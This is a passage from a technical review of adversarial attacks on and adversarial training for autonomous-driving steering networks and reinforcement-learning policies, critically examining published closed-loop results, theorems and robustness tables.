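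Results from Nadella and colleagues also show that a percentage reduction in error can make a defence look better than it is. They added attention modules, which help a network weight the important parts of an image, and reduced the error under PGD by 46% to 54%. At the smaller of their two budgets, the squared error fell from 4.76 to 2.58. The angles are in radians, so the typical error was still about 92°, compared with 13° on clean images. The larger budget was 300 times the smaller, yet it raised the undefended network's squared error only from 4.76 to 5.85, which suggests that the attack used it poorly.

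Weather training seems to give some protection against adversarial noise computed on another network, and it may well be worth using for that reason. None of these studies tested it against an attacker who has the defended network's weights. Deng's results give little reason for optimism there, since even training on real adversarial images left the success rates of most attacks near 100%.

### Recent work on steering networks

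DAVE-2 is a decade old but still a standard target for attacks. In *Adversarial Object-Aware Steering Attacks for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Jeon, Yook and colleagues trained a generator to make it steer into a chosen object in Udacity's simulator. The car hit the object in 90% of 40 attempts, compared with 17.5% under random noise and 10% with no noise. The objects stood still and the car drove at 15 km/h or less, but a collision is a much better criterion of success than a steering-angle threshold. Jeon and colleagues leave defences to future work.

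Corrupted images also remain a problem. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Gaussian noise reduced a lane-keeping system's success rate in the Udacity simulator from 100% to 86%. In the runs it completed, steering jitter rose from 2.8% to 44.8%, which single-frame accuracy doesn't measure. An alternative to training on corrupted images is to adapt the model while it is in use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for six end-to-end planners under the heaviest setting of Gaussian noise. On average, adaptation recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collision rate. These are open-loop scores on nuScenes and have the weaknesses of any such score.

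Dinashi reports the most encouraging result against deliberate attacks. The lane-keeping system uses one network to detect the lane and another to turn the camera image and the detected lane into a steering angle. Attacks on the steering network caused failures quickly, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger budgets to do similar harm. Dinashi therefore applied adversarial training only to the steering network, which made it substantially less sensitive to FGSM and PGD attacks and improved safety when the system drove in CARLA.

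## Adversarially trained steering networks driven in simulation

Dinashi's result conflicts with the best-known closed-loop experiments on adversarial training, which come from two papers led by Mathias Lechner. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tried it on a small wheeled robot, found that the robot behaved worse, and offered a theorem to explain why. In the follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tried several remedies from image classification research on a simulated car steered by the 160-by-48 image networks mentioned earlier. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they recomputed the attack throughout training in both papers.

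### Three error patterns

Two controllers with the same average error can behave very differently. In the 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues set a threshold η on the loss, above which an output counts as wrong, and define three patterns:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above η, when every other input within a distance ε has a loss below η. A car might jerk its wheel for one frame and steer correctly in the next.
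- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input, as when a network always steers 2° too far to the left.
- A conditional error is a set of inputs with an average loss above η, when the average over all other inputs is below η. A network that fails only in tight left-hand bends has this fault.

A car recovers from one bad frame much more easily than from a constant bias, so transient errors are the least worrying kind for steering, unless they are frequent. They matter more in a classifier that switches a robot on and off, because one wrong frame can change what the robot does from then on.

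### A theorem about where the errors go

Adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood of each training image. The 2021 paper generalizes this to safety-domain training, in which the developer chooses any regions $D_1,\dots,D_k$ of the input space and a required output $z_j$ for each. The robot navigates by lidar, a laser scanner that returns 541 distances. One of its regions contains scans in which three neighbouring rays all measure 20 cm or less, and there the network must output something other than forward motion. Training minimizes

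$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}L\big(z_j,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

The second sum adds up the worst loss in each region and is weighted by $\lambda$. The objective reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the first sum is dropped and the regions are ε-neighbourhoods of the training images.

Training continues until the worst loss in every region is at most some threshold $\delta$. Writing $D$ for all the regions together, the theorem states that on new data

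$$\mathbb E\big[L\mid x\in D\big]\ \le\ \delta\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[L\mid x\notin D\big].$$

The expected loss inside the protected regions is thus no higher than the loss outside them. The left half follows from the stopping rule, as long as each region's required output is the correct one. The right half rests on two assumptions: the training loss is a lower bound on the expected loss on new data, and $\delta$ is no higher than the training loss. (The first assumption concerns all new data, while the proof applies it only to data outside the regions. This gap is harmless. If the overall average is at least $\delta$ and the average inside is at most $\delta$, the average outside has to be at least $\delta$.)

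Training loss is usually lower than test loss, since a network fits data it has seen better than data it hasn't. Adversarial training can easily reverse this, because it minimizes the loss on attacked images, which are harder than the clean ones the robot will meet. With a budget of one brightness level, the robot's gesture classifier got 52.0% of attacked training images right and 92.8% of clean validation images. Accuracy isn't loss, but with a gap that large the training loss was very probably higher than the validation loss, which is the reverse of the proof's assumption. The lidar network fits the assumption better, with 99.7% accuracy in training and 76.8% in validation at the mildest safety level.

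A worse problem is that the paper states the assumption about $\delta$ for the total training loss, including the worst-case term, but the proof uses it for the ordinary term alone. Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.02, the average worst-case loss is 0.05, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The total of 0.07 exceeds $\delta$, as the paper requires, but the ordinary loss doesn't, so the right half of the inequality no longer follows.

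The proof fails almost entirely for ordinary adversarial training. Every training image lies inside its own protected neighbourhood, so its loss is at most $\delta$, and the average can reach $\delta$ only if every image has a loss of exactly $\delta$. The theorem is more useful for regions that contain little of the training data, as the lidar regions probably do.

Even there, it compares two sets of inputs for one network. It doesn't compare that network with a normally trained one, so it can't show that the protection made anything worse. Lechner and colleagues get closer to this with two further assumptions: the loss at one input doesn't depend on the loss at inputs far away, and retraining leaves the loss at each input about the same. If a protected network then does worse than a normal one on some input, that input must lie near the edge of a protected region. (The paper's formula has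 the inequality the wrong way round and places such inputs far from the regions.)

Trials on the physical robot fit this prediction for lidar. The unprotected network completed all seven test courses, and networks at three increasingly strict safety levels completed five, four and none. All three safety-trained networks failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. At the two milder levels, the robot failed only while moving forward, when its scans were close to the forbidden ones. The gesture classifier made two mistakes over seven scenarios after normal training, two at ε = 1 and 18 at ε = 2. However, the ε = 2 classifier had barely learned its task, probably because the researchers retrained only its last few layers. It got 32.5% of attacked training images right, while always answering "idle" would have scored about 45%.

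### A recorded road, re-rendered

The driving experiment used VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VISTA 2.0*, describe how it produces each camera image:

1. Move the virtual car according to its steering, using a model of its motion.
2. Find the recorded frame closest to the car's new position.
3. Project that frame into three dimensions.
4. Render the scene from where the car now is.

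The policy therefore receives real photographs, slightly shifted, and its mistakes affect the next image it sees. The method works only near the recorded path, but that range is wide enough to simulate a car drifting off the road. Amini and colleagues trained policies in VISTA and ran them unmodified in a full-size car, which is good evidence that the images are realistic. They also found that some policies using event cameras, which record changes in brightness, appeared to work in open-loop tests but failed catastrophically when they drove. Those policies had learned to infer the steering from the motion it caused in the image instead of from the road.

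A human driver recorded the training data for the follow-up's networks on a test track in summer and winter. The networks learned to predict the curvature of the road ahead. Lechner and colleagues then let them steer on separate recordings from summer and winter, and from autumn and night, which were not in the training data. They compared five networks, three of which share the baseline's design, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that scans the image with small filters.

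| Network | Parameters | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline CNN | 440,000 | Four convolutional layers |
| Large CNN | 7.7 million | Five layers with up to 1,024 filters each |
| Vision transformer | 2.0 million | Splits the image into 40 patches and uses attention to relate them |
| Smooth CNN | 440,000 | Baseline with the activation $x/(1+e^{-x})$ instead of $\max(0,x)$ |
| High-decay CNN | 440,000 | Baseline with weight decay, a pull of the weights towards zero, five times as strong |

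Earlier work on image classifiers had found that smooth activations and stronger weight decay help adversarial training, and that vision transformers resist attacks better than CNNs. The reason for using a larger network is theoretical. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training samples, but fitting them smoothly, so that small input changes cause only small output changes, takes at least $nd$ parameters for inputs of $d$ numbers. Since $d$ is 23,040 here, even the large CNN has only enough parameters to fit 334 images smoothly. The true requirement may be much lower, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, but the large CNN is still not a decisive test of the theory.

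Lechner and colleagues trained every network at nine budgets, from ε = 0 (normal training) to ε = 8. The budgets are presumably in brightness levels out of 255, because the networks rescale each image to unit standard deviation, and a change of eight standard deviations would destroy it. The training attack was iterative FGSM, which takes $k$ steps of size $\epsilon/k$ and so can't exceed the budget. Each of the 45 networks then drove 100 times in each of the four conditions, for 18,000 runs in all. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

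### Crashes with nobody attacking

On roads like those in the training data, four of the five normally trained networks finished all their runs. The table shows the number of crashes in 200 runs, 100 in summer and 100 in winter.

| Training budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CNN | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 41 | 51 | 54 | 63 |
| Large CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 39 |
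| Vision transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Smooth CNN | 3 | 5 | 21 | 54 | 67 | 101 | 103 | 149 | 159 |
| High-decay CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 33 | 68 | 85 | 86 |

Small budgets did little harm to driving. The large CNN had no crashes up to ε = 2, and the vision transformer had none at ε = 3. From ε = 4 upwards, every network crashed at least twice. The vision transformer did best at ε = 8, but it still left the road in 4.5% of runs. Winter was usually harder than summer. At ε = 8, for example, the baseline crashed 12 times in summer and 51 times in winter.

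In autumn the cost appears at the smallest budget. These are crashes in 100 runs:

| Training budget ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CNN | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 61 | 64 | 91 | 89 | 85 |
| Large CNN | 1 | 14 | 42 | 55 | 67 | 83 | 81 | 80 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 43 | 65 | 67 | 74 | 91 | 69 | 84 | 78 |
| Smooth CNN | 1 | 45 | 60 | 86 | 87 | 91 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
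| High-decay CNN | 7 | 32 | 59 | 62 | 59 | 70 | 88 | 89 | 87 |

After normal training, the five networks generalized well to autumn, averaging two crashes per 100 runs. With adversarial training, the average was 33 at ε = 1 and 85 at ε = 8. The vision transformer trained at ε = 3 completed all 200 summer and winter runs without crashing, but crashed in 67 of its 100 autumn runs. Testing it only on familiar roads would have suggested that adversarial training had made it robust without making its driving worse.

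At night, the normally trained networks already crashed in 36 to 71 of 100 runs, so adversarial training had less room to make driving worse. The adversarially trained networks crashed in 60 to 97.

It is unclear why the networks do so much worse in autumn. One plausible reason, based on the four-pixel example, is that adversarial training makes a network less responsive to faint signals, which might include the cues that let a normal network recognize a road in a season it has never seen. The crash counts don't test this explanation.

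The crash counts are also noisier than they look. Lechner and colleagues repeated every training run with five random seeds for the gesture and lidar tasks, but report no repeats for driving. As the budget rises from 5 to 7, the vision transformer's autumn crashes fall from 91 to 69 and then rise to 84. If the runs are independent, chance would explain a difference of perhaps ten crashes in 100 runs, so much of the jump probably comes from one trained network happening to be better than another. Small differences between neighbouring cells therefore mean nothing, but the overall rise with the budget is far too large and consistent to be an accident of training.

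### No drive under attack

All these crashes happened without an attacker, so the experiment measures how much adversarial training harms ordinary driving, not how much it helps under attack. Prediction errors can't establish that either, because fooling the network doesn't always change how the car steers, as *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* found.

The crash rates without attacks are still enough for a rough estimate of when the robust network is safer. In the best case for the defence, every attack makes the normal network crash, and no attack adds to the robust network's crashes. If the normal network never crashes without an attack, and the robust one crashes on a share $c$ of all drives, the robust one is safer only when attackers strike more than a share $c$ of drives. For the vision transformer at ε = 8, $c$ is 4.5% in summer and winter and 78%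 in autumn.

Very few cars are attacked on one drive in twenty, let alone three in four. Lechner's conclusion that normal training is preferable therefore holds for most of these networks at any likely rate of attack, even though nobody measured the benefit of adversarial training. The conclusion would change if an attacker could hit a whole fleet at once, or if the perturbation budget were small and the car stayed on familiar roads. The vision transformer at ε = 3 had no crashes in 200 runs on familiar roads, which is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%. If the true rate is near zero, even modest protection could be worth having.

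The stronger claims in the follow-up don't have this support. According to the 2022 abstract, the side effects of adversarial training outweigh the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. In the 2023 journal version, Lechner and colleagues make a different claim, that the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs "the improved robustness" by an order of magnitude. The driving data can't support this second claim because they include no measure of robustness. In the gesture data, the gain in robustness is larger than the loss of accuracy, at least in percentage points. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, training at ε = 4 raised accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0% and lowered accuracy on a separate set of clean images from 93.5% to 68.6%, so the gain was three times the loss. Whether this is a good trade again depends on how often attacks occur.

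### Do larger models close the gap?

In familiar conditions, the choice of network made a large difference. At ε = 8, the baseline crashed 63 times in 200 runs, the large CNN 39 times and the vision transformer 9 times. Size can't fully explain this, since the transformer has about a quarter of the large CNN's parameters. The advantage disappears in autumn, where those three networks crashed 85, 86 and 78 times in 100 runs, and at ε = 5 the large CNN did clearly worse than the baseline. The smooth activation made driving worse in every condition, despite its good record on image classifiers. Stronger weight decay helped slightly at small perturbation budgets and hurt at large ones.

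The gesture and lidar tests gave similarly mixed results. Lechner and colleagues retrained all layers of the gesture classifiers this time, and added adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights as well as its input. Larger ResNets did not improve results without weight perturbation. ResNet101 at ε = 4 scored about 42% on clean images, roughly what it would get by always answering "idle". On lidar, widening the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters gained at most a few points, and no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% validation accuracy the robot needs.

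The best gesture result came from ViT-Large, a pretrained vision transformer with 304 million parameters. After training at ε = 8 with weight perturbation, it scored 89.7% under attack and 88.9% on clean images. After normal training, it scored 20.8% under attack and 85.9% on clean images, so the adversarial training made it far more robust with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. A smaller transformer with normal training did best on clean images, at 94.1%. The physical robot needed about 90% accuracy to work acceptably.

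Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest that larger transformers and better training methods may eventually close the gap altogether. The gesture data offer some support for this, but their largest driving network has only one-fortieth as many parameters as ViT-Large. Success on gestures also wouldn't show that larger networks can close the gap in driving, because the gesture test has no counterpart to the autumn runs, where size gave no consistent advantage.

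### Later closed-loop results

Zhang, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and transferable end-to-end navigation against disturbances and external attacks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They reviewed real accidents involving self-driving cars, simulated similar disturbances and attacks in the sensor data, and used adversarial training to prepare navigation networks for them. Their abstract claims that a network combining several kinds of sensor was more robust, both in a self-driving simulator and in the real world. This contradicts Lechner's conclusion, but the abstract gives no crash rates with and without an attacker to compare with his.

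Dinashi's lane-keeping test comes closest to the missing experiment. Adversarial training may have done less harm there because the steering network also receives the detected lane, whereas Lechner's networks had to find the road from pixels alone. A later section covers closed-loop tests of larger adversarially trained planners.

Work on robot arms has tried to protect clean performance directly. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defended OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of an arm. Their attacker places a printed-style patch in the camera's view. The defence retrains only the visual encoder, the part that turns the image into features, with two goals:

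- On an image with a patch, the new encoder should produce the features that the original encoder produces without the patch.
- On a clean image, it should produce the same features as the original encoder.

The patch keeps changing during training and regularly restarts from random noise, so the encoder can't simply learn to ignore one pattern. In simulated manipulation tasks, where the model controls the arm, the defence reduced failures under this attack and under older patch attacks that were not used in training. The clean-image term is a sensible way to address the drawback that Lechner measured, since it penalizes the encoder for drifting from one that already works. But it can only do this on images like those in the training set, so a car trained in summer and winter would not get this protection in autumn.

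*RobustVLA* (2025) covers a wider range of disturbances, with 17 that affect the model's actions as well as its inputs. During training, a search algorithm finds the disturbance that currently does the most harm, much as Shen and colleagues searched for the worst weather. The model also learns to cope with worst-case noise in its actions. Averaged over the 17 disturbances, success rose by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and by 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm under disturbance, the method beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had only 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points when they had enough. These are large gains in closed loop, but a fixed list of disturbances is weaker than an attack that optimizes every pixel.

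Some driving research uses the term "closed-loop adversarial training" for training against hostile traffic instead of altered images. *CAT* (2023) trained the same kind of policy in four ways on 400 recorded scenes: with the original traffic, with rule-based attacks by other cars, with attacks computed in advance, and with new attacks computed against the policy as it learned. The new attacks produced a better policy, which supports recomputing the attack during training. Rule-based attacks made the policy so cautious that it completed less of its routes.

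In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a policy trained against hostile traffic also drove best in normal traffic. It completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for a policy trained with CAT, and drove faster. Its collision rate was 0.16 compared with 0.18, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation. The better driving in normal traffic is consistent with the VISTA results, because avoiding a car that cuts in is part of driving well. Pixel noise doesn't change the road, and a network that learns to ignore it may also ignore faint but real features of the road.

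## Reinforcement learning with perturbed observations: the state-adversarial method

Lechner's networks learned from a recorded driver, so each training image had a correct answer that no attack could change. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the rewards that follow its own actions. If an attacker misleads it during training, it drives badly and then learns from that driving. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable, while weak ones produce little robustness.

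In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020; not the Zhang whose team defended UniAD) trained the policy without an attacker and penalized it for changing its actions when its observations changed slightly. They derived the penalty from the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a model of attacked observations that much of the later work uses.

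### A decision process with a false observation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy observes the state $s$ and draws an action $a$ from a distribution $\pi(a|s)$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the policy receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

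The state-adversarial version adds an attacker $\nu$, which gives the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, usually all states within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the true one. The policy draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true $s$. For example, if a car's GPS reading is two metres too far left, the policy steers as if the car were there, but the car moves from its true position.

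The state-adversarial problem differs from a partially observed decision process, the standard model for noisy sensors, because the attacker chooses the error after studying the policy, so a new policy will face a new pattern of errors. In the standard model, each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities, and the policy can learn how the sensor errs and allow for it. If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary partially observed one, as the same team proved a year later.

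### The worst attacker exists, but the best policy may not

For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the worst attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

We can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This works because the attacker faces an ordinary decision process. The fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment, its action is to choose a false state, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. There is therefore an optimal attacker that needs neither randomness nor memory.

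Finding the best policy is much harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states arranged in a loop. In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next one. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show the policy any state in place of the true one.

| Policy | Value of state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
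|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin in every state, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is optimal without an attacker loses all its reward. In state 1 the attacker shows it state 2, so it stays, and in states 2 and 3 the attacker shows it state 1, so it moves on. The same attack works on every policy that stays in some states and moves on from others. The coin-tossing policy ignores its observation, so the attacker can't hurt it. No deterministic policy matches or beats the coin-tossing policy in all three states, whereas in an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy always would.

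No policy is best in every state, either. To be worth 100 in states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay there. If it has any chance of leaving state 1, the attacker can show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3, and it will sometimes leave. It must therefore stay in state 1 too, where it earns nothing and the coin-tossing policy would have earned 50.

All this applies only to policies that use only the current observation. In this example the moves are deterministic, so a policy that knew where it started could work out its true state by remembering its actions and would earn 100 despite the attacker.

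*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) shows that the policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under attack if no permitted perturbation makes the true state look like one that calls for a different action. Under mild continuity conditions, this requirement is met for almost every state with a single best action once the perturbation budget is small enough. The exceptions lie close to points where the best action changes, which are common in driving. For example, a car waiting to turn across traffic is near such a point when a gap is only just long enough.

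### A very loose bound

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. The value lost to the worst attacker satisfies

$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. This distance is 0 for the coin-tosser, which indeed loses nothing.

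With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. But values lie between −100 and 100, so no attacker can reduce them by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if every permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities by about 1% or less. For a policy that draws its steering angle from a normal distribution, this means the mean can shift by at most a fortieth of the standard deviation.

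The constant is so large because the bound covers the worst case. With discounting, the effective horizon is about 100 steps. At each step the attacker can change the action with probability $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, and a single wrong action might lower the return by the full 200, which gives a constant of 100 × 200 = 20,000. A single wrong action can be that harmful in driving, but most are not.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is exactly 20,000 here. The original proof dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. The corrected version also averages $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ over the states the policy visits when it is not under attack, instead of taking its maximum over all states.

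The bound is far too loose to certify a policy, but it shows developers what to reduce, which is how much the policy's actions change under perturbation. If the actions barely change, an attacker has little influence. The developer can penalize the change directly and choose the weight of the penalty by experiment, so the size of $\alpha$ doesn't matter. However, a policy may also change its actions in ways that do no harm, and the penalty treats a harmless change and a fatal one alike if they are the same size. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of smoothness penalties in general, which they say ignore how the environment responds to an action.

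### The penalty in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For continuous actions such as steering, the network outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ of a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. Total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues use the inequality $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ and penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The training objective becomes

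$$\min_\theta\ L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\tfrac12\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight of the penalty. For a single steering angle with a standard deviation of 1°, a perturbation that moves the mean by 1° adds 0.5 to the sum, and one that moves it by 3° adds 4.5. Training, known as SA-PPO, repeats these steps:

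1. Run the current policy without an attacker and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average from that state.
3. For each recorded state, search the permitted set for the false state that moves the action distribution most.
4. Adjust the weights to make the better actions more likely and the movement found in step 3 smaller. PPO limits how far the action probabilities can change in one round.

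The budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training.

In step 3, the gradient is zero at the true state, the same difficulty FGSM has with a perfectly predicted steering angle. One solution, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is to take ten gradient steps with random noise added. Like PGD, it may miss the worst false state. The other solution, convex relaxation, replaces each non-linear part of the network with simple limits and computes how far the output could move. This overestimates the true maximum, so reducing the estimate also limits the true maximum. Convex relaxation takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

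### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to move forward without falling. The table gives the average return (total reward) without an attacker, then under the most damaging of five white-box and random attacks. Of the two new attacks, one maximizes the change in the action, and the other estimates the value of each action and pushes the policy towards those with low value.

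| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| PPO, half its training steps attacked | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| SA-PPO, noisy gradient search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

The penalty roughly doubled the return under attack on the first two robots and, with the better search, raised it about sevenfold on Humanoid. It lowered the clean return by at most 3%, and on Humanoid the clean return improved, a result that held over at least 15 training runs.

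The second row of the table overstates the weakness of adversarial training. The attack used in training looked for false states with a low value, which do not necessarily provoke a bad action. When the team retested this kind of training in 2021, the policies avoided the collapse shown in the table, reaching a clean return of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d, but they still did badly under attack.

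On Atari games, where the input is an image, the penalty discourages changes in the top-ranked action. Perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel cut an ordinary network's Pong score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. The network trained with convex relaxation still scored 21, and the relaxation proved that no perturbation within this limit could change any of its actions in the tested games. In RoadRunner, this could be proved for only 47.5% of actions. Without perturbations, training with the relaxation lowered scores by about 12% in Freeway and 6% in BankHeist. If some actions can change, a guarantee for a whole drive requires checking every possible continuation, which soon becomes impractical. Such guarantees therefore rely on other methods, such as smoothed policies.

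### An attacker that learns

The five attacks choose each false state by a fixed rule. But finding the worst attack means solving an ordinary decision process, so reinforcement learning can train the attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with PPO. The attacking network sees the true state and outputs a perturbation within the budget, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training it requires running the policy many times and observing the policy's rewards, but not access to the policy's weights or gradients.

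Earlier attacks on ordinary PPO made the four-legged Ant robot stop, with a return of 268, while the learned attacker made it walk backwards, with a return of −872. Policies trained with the penalty were also weaker than they had seemed. The learned attacker cut their return by a further 26% on Ant, 21% on Walker2d, 8% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper, compared with the best earlier attack. They still performed far better than undefended policies.

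Zhang and colleagues use a small grid of squares to explain the remaining weakness. The policy is a lookup table, so there is no neural network to smooth. An attacker who can report a neighbouring square as the agent's position still makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. With the attacker held fixed, a planner for partially observed problems found a policy with eight memory states that reached the goal almost as well as if there were no attack. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the decisions themselves, and memory can help correct it.

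Their defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), holds the attacker fixed while the policy trains under attack, then holds the policy fixed while the attacker trains, and repeats. They combined it with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The worst attack in this table is the lowest result over six kinds, including hundreds of separately configured attackers:

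| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

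Policies trained against a learned attacker (ATLA), without memory or the penalty, did worse under attack than policies trained with the penalty (SA-PPO) on all four robots, although the paper's text says they did better on two. Memory without ATLA didn't help much. Policies that combined memory, a learned attacker and the penalty did best on all four.

The table also shows that the penalty reduced the clean return by 25% on Ant and 49% on HalfCheetah, a loss that did not appear in the 2020 results. SA-PPO on HalfCheetah therefore beats ordinary PPO only when attackers target nearly half of all runs, by the same calculation we used for Lechner's cars. For the full combination the figure is about 15%, which is much lower but still far above any likely rate of attack on cars.

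### Stronger attackers and later defences

Later attackers exposed more weaknesses. PA-AD first chooses a target action and then computes a perturbation to make the policy take it. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this makes learned attacks practical on images, which have too many pixels for the 2021 attacker. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues rewarded the attacker for exploring unfamiliar states as well as for doing damage. Their attackers cut the return of policies trained with WocaR, then a leading defence, by 34% to 54% on four tasks. One walking robot had learned to keep its body low for stability. The older learned attacker couldn't topple it, but theirs made it lean forward and fall. A policy that withstood one version of their attack could fail against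 another.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. It found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one defence are often useless against another, so an experimenter who tries only a few settings may miss the damaging ones. The researchers trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The figures below come from this paper and its companion, which corrected the bound. Each cell shows the clean return, then the return against the strongest attacker.

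| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| ATLA, no memory | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR with SA penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
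| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

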